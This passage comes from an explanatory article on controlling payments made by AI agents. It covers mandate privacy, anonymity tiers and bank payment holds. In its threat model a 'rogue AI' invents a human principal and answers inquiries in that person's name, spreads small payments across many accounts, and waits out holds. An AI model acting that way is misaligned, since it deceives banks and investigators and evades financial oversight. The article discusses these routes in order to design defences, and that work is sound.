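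Mandates also reveal a lot about their owners. If a supplier saw the owner's intent mandate, it would know she was willing to pay $2,000 and could raise its price from $1,800. AP2 uses a format that lets the holder show some parts of a credential and hide others. Gong thinks cryptography may eventually let an agent prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule, but describes this as a specialized technique that can't replace good management.

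Neither method fully helps someone who doesn't want a payment company to know who they are. If every agent needed a named principal, people who use crypto for privacy would have to give up some of that privacy or stop using agents. With tiers, they could stay anonymous for small payments. A rogue AI could use the same allowance, but it would need a great many accounts to move much money.

### Holds that end before the inquiry does

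Four days may be too short for an inquiry. According to Frontier Economics, British banks closed 78 percent of scam refund claims within five business days, but those claims made up only 60 percent of the total value, so larger cases tended to take longer. An inquiry into a rogue AI would probably be even slower, because a scam victim usually wants to help the bank, while the AI might invent a principal and answer questions in that person's name.

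When the British rule was new, banks asked the Financial Conduct Authority what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had found nothing more. The regulator answered that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank can refuse a payment. The bank therefore has to refuse on those ordinary grounds or make the payment.

A longer hold for everyone would be a poor solution because it would mostly harm honest customers. If the evidence is strong enough, the bank can ask the police to seek a court order. If it isn't, the bank could end the hold but limit payments to new recipients for a few months. A rogue AI could easily wait out a four-day hold, but at $500 a day, moving $1 million to new recipients would take more than five years. An honest business under the same limit could still pay its staff and regular suppliers, though it might have trouble taking on a new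 supplier.
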